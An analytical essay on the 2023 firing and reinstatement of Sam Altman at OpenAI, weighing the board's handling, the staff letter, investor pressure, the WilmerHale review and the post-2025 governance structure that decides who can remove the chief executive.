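Someone could believe most of what the directors said about Altman and still think his removal was unjustified, or that it was justified but badly handled. In November 2023, his defenders tended to argue that it was both unjustified and badly handled, partly because the board had told them so little about its reasons. The evidence that the directors mishandled the removal is much stronger than the evidence that they had no grounds for it.

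At Musk's trial in May 2026, Altman would not concede that the old board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. He said he was angry and hurt, and at first did not want to go back. He compared returning to running into a "burning building" to save it, and said he was willing to return only if the old directors left and a stable new board that "would work with me" replaced them. California Insider reported that Musk's lawyer also pressed him about vetting the new directors with Nadella's approval.

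The directors would agree that trust had broken down, so the dispute is over who was to blame. Altman's condition for returning is more revealing because, while most chief executives want a board they can work with, OpenAI's founders had given its board the power to overrule the chief executive.

Brockman wrote on the day of the removal that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened by what the board did today", according to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* (2023). He had his own grievance, because he had lost his position as chair that day. He objected strongly enough to resign, but he was poorly placed to judge the evidence against Altman because the other board members had kept their deliberations from him.

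### How the directors carried it out

Nadella testified that he had no advance notice and learned of the firing when someone pulled him out of a meeting, The Wealth Advisor reported. He also said he never got a full explanation. Courthouse News quotes him calling the board's conduct "amateur city". He suspected jealousy had played some part, though he seems to have been guessing.

Ronan Farrow told Nilay Patel in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the directors had followed legal advice that some of them now consider bad, reduced their complaints to a lack of candour, and then essentially stopped taking calls. According to Farrow, Nadella called Reid Hoffman, the former OpenAI director, who asked around but couldn't find out why Altman had been fired either. People assumed that such a sudden dismissal must involve something like embezzlement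 or a sex crime. When no such scandal emerged, few people had heard the board's real argument, which was about an accumulation of smaller deceptions. One former director told Farrow that the board had been "very JV" (junior varsity, a school's second team).

The directors had a reason to keep their plan secret. Sutskever had feared that Altman would find a way to stop them, and a warning to Microsoft might have reached him. Once Altman knew, that reason no longer applied, and they could have given Nadella and the senior staff one or two concrete examples, such as the disputed safety approvals for GPT-4. This might not have saved the directors, since much of Sutskever's evidence was second-hand, but they asked hundreds of people to accept a drastic decision based only on the claim that Altman had not been consistently candid.

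The directors had not prepared for the staff's reaction either. According to the summary OpenAI published, the WilmerHale lawyers later found that the directors had expected the removal to ease the company's internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

### What the staff letter shows

By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97 percent) had signed the letter to the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted the directors to resign, Altman and Brockman to return, and new independent directors to take over. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes their complaint that the board had replaced Murati against the company's interests while its executives were working around the clock for a settlement. The signatories called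 the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI".

The employees wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, a looser threat than many headlines implied. It was still credible because Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, SBS reported. If most of them had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff.

The 97 percent figure is limited evidence of confidence in Altman, because the passages quoted above are about the board's competence. Many signatories surely did admire him, and they asked for him by name, but the staff had not seen Sutskever's memos and so could not have weighed the case against him. Many employees also held equity, and a planned sale would have let them cash in some of their shares. A collapse of the company would have wiped out much of the value of that equity.

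Sutskever signed to save the company despite what he had written in his memo, which shows that a person could sign without trusting Altman. He was only one of 747 signatories, and an unusual one, so we can't infer much from his motives about how common that reasoning was. Staff probably also felt some social pressure to sign, because by Monday evening a refusal would have been conspicuous. I would treat the letter as strong evidence that the staff thought the directors had endangered OpenAI, but as weak evidence about whether Altman had been honest with them.

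### Microsoft and the investors

Nadella acted before the staff did, and by Saturday 18 November he had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house Altman's team, according to documents shown in court and reported by California Insider. He said he did not want the team to start a separate company, or recruiters to poach employees. He also had to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. The job offer protected Microsoft's investment because the company would get either the staff or a restored OpenAI. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that on the Monday Microsoft was also signalling it would not oppose Altman's return to his old job.

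Musk alleged in his lawsuit that Microsoft helped engineer a "coup" and seize OpenAI's board. The verdict did not resolve that claim. Nadella's testimony is consistent with a simpler account, in which the removal surprised him and he then used his considerable leverage.

Other investors openly pushed for Altman's return. In the interview with Farrow, Patel recalled that the position of Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm and OpenAI investor, was "we went to war" to get him back. Farrow said that several investors had acted on very partial information, and that some now think they would have been more concerned if they had known the full claims. One prominent investor told him they had given Altman the benefit of the doubt and had since concluded that he had not changed. Others disagreed. Investors risk little by expressing regret two years later, and they would have had the same financial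 reasons to want Altman back even if the board had shown them everything. Still, if they did not know the charges, their support for him is not evidence that the charges were weak.

### The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale conducted the only formal inquiry into the removal. Farrow said the departing directors had demanded it as a condition of leaving. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, their advisers and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They examined the complaints that had reached the old board and other issues they found themselves. OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024.

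The findings gave each side some support. The lawyers concluded that the board's statement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". They attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, and found that it did not stem from worries about safety or security, the speed of AI development, the company's finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners. They also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

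The last finding means only that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to dismiss him. The lawyers accepted that the directors had discretion to do so, and did not find that they lacked sufficient grounds. The published summary also doesn't settle whether Altman deceived anyone. According to the summary, the board's statement accurately gave its reasons, but the directors could have sincerely held those reasons and still been mistaken. Fortune (2024) noted that the summary doesn't explain what caused the loss of trust, which is its most important omission.

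The review is hard to dispute on the procedural criticisms. Sutskever had not spoken to the people named in his memo, and the directors did not put the allegations to Altman before voting. A hearing would have risked leaks, but it might have given the directors a stronger case or a reason not to remove him.

Based on the review, the new board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined it as a director. Three others joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. These changes were sensible for any growing company, but they also addressed the old directors' complaints about Altman's outside interests and the board's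 dependence on him for information.

Taylor and Summers defended the review in The Economist on 30 May 2024, after Toner and McCauley had published their criticisms there. According to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they rejected the claim that AI safety concerns had made the removal necessary. They also wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of nearly daily contact. They replied to Toner's complaint about ChatGPT that OpenAI had released it as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

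Their point about ChatGPT is partly fair, since nobody at OpenAI expected such a success and the launch looks more important now than it did then. But they did not say that anyone had told the board about it. Altman's openness with the new directors is also poor evidence of how he treated the old ones, because he had just lost his job over questions about his candour and had good reason to be careful.

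Later criticism focused on the lack of a written report from WilmerHale. Farrow said that he and Marantz had confirmed that the firm delivered its findings only in oral briefings, and that the public received only a press release of about 800 words. He contrasted this with WilmerHale's inquiries into the collapsed companies Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. A company that expects lawsuits has an ordinary reason to avoid a written report, because an opponent may obtain it. But without one, nobody outside a small group could check whether the findings justified the board's confidence.

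Even the size of that group is in dispute. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board later had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this a lie, though Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed. Farrow added that if OpenAI goes public, shareholders could use Delaware law to demand the underlying records.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive now

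CBC asked who controls the technology. In the autumn of 2023, the legal answer was any four of OpenAI's six directors. That changed on 28 October 2025, when the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. According to OpenAI, the Foundation held 26 percent of the Group at the closing, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explained that the limit on investors' returns was gone. OpenAI has since raised money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, so these percentages have probably changed.

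Ownership matters less than the right to choose directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. As in other corporations, the company's board hires and fires the chief executive. If the Foundation wanted Altman out and the company's directors refused, the Foundation could replace them with people who agreed.

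In practice, the two boards have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment written a year after the deal, counts eleven directors at the Foundation. All but two also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are the computer scientist Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. If a simple majority is still enough, it now takes six votes to start a removal like the one four directors carried out in 2023. Altman has one of the eleven votes, and D'Angelo is the only one of those four directors who remains. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the newest directors on both boards are David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined in July 2026 as the company considered a stock market listing.

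Shareholders have gained some formal power too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the original plan, notes that a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove company directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carried one vote, their 2025 stakes would have let them remove directors without the Foundation, but only with Microsoft's support, and they could not choose the replacements. In 2023 investors had no such vote but still got the board they wanted in five days.

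The Foundation kept one power it can use without dismissing anybody, which is to halt the release of a model through the safety committee that Kolter chairs. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get. This partly addresses McCauley's complaint that the old board learned only what Altman told it, although the information still comes from the company. Outside safety, the Foundation has lost power. Not For Private Gain notes that the Foundation no longer manages the business directly and that Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI, which the old licence excluded.

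The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because the charity had never imposed its values on the business. Altman's removal is arguably an exception, though its quick reversal supports Weissman's wider point. Altman now runs both the Foundation and the company, and at the trial Musk's lawyer asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. After some resistance, Altman answered, "I have no present intent of doing so." The other directors could still outvote him, but the agreement with California does not protect them if the staff threaten to leave again.
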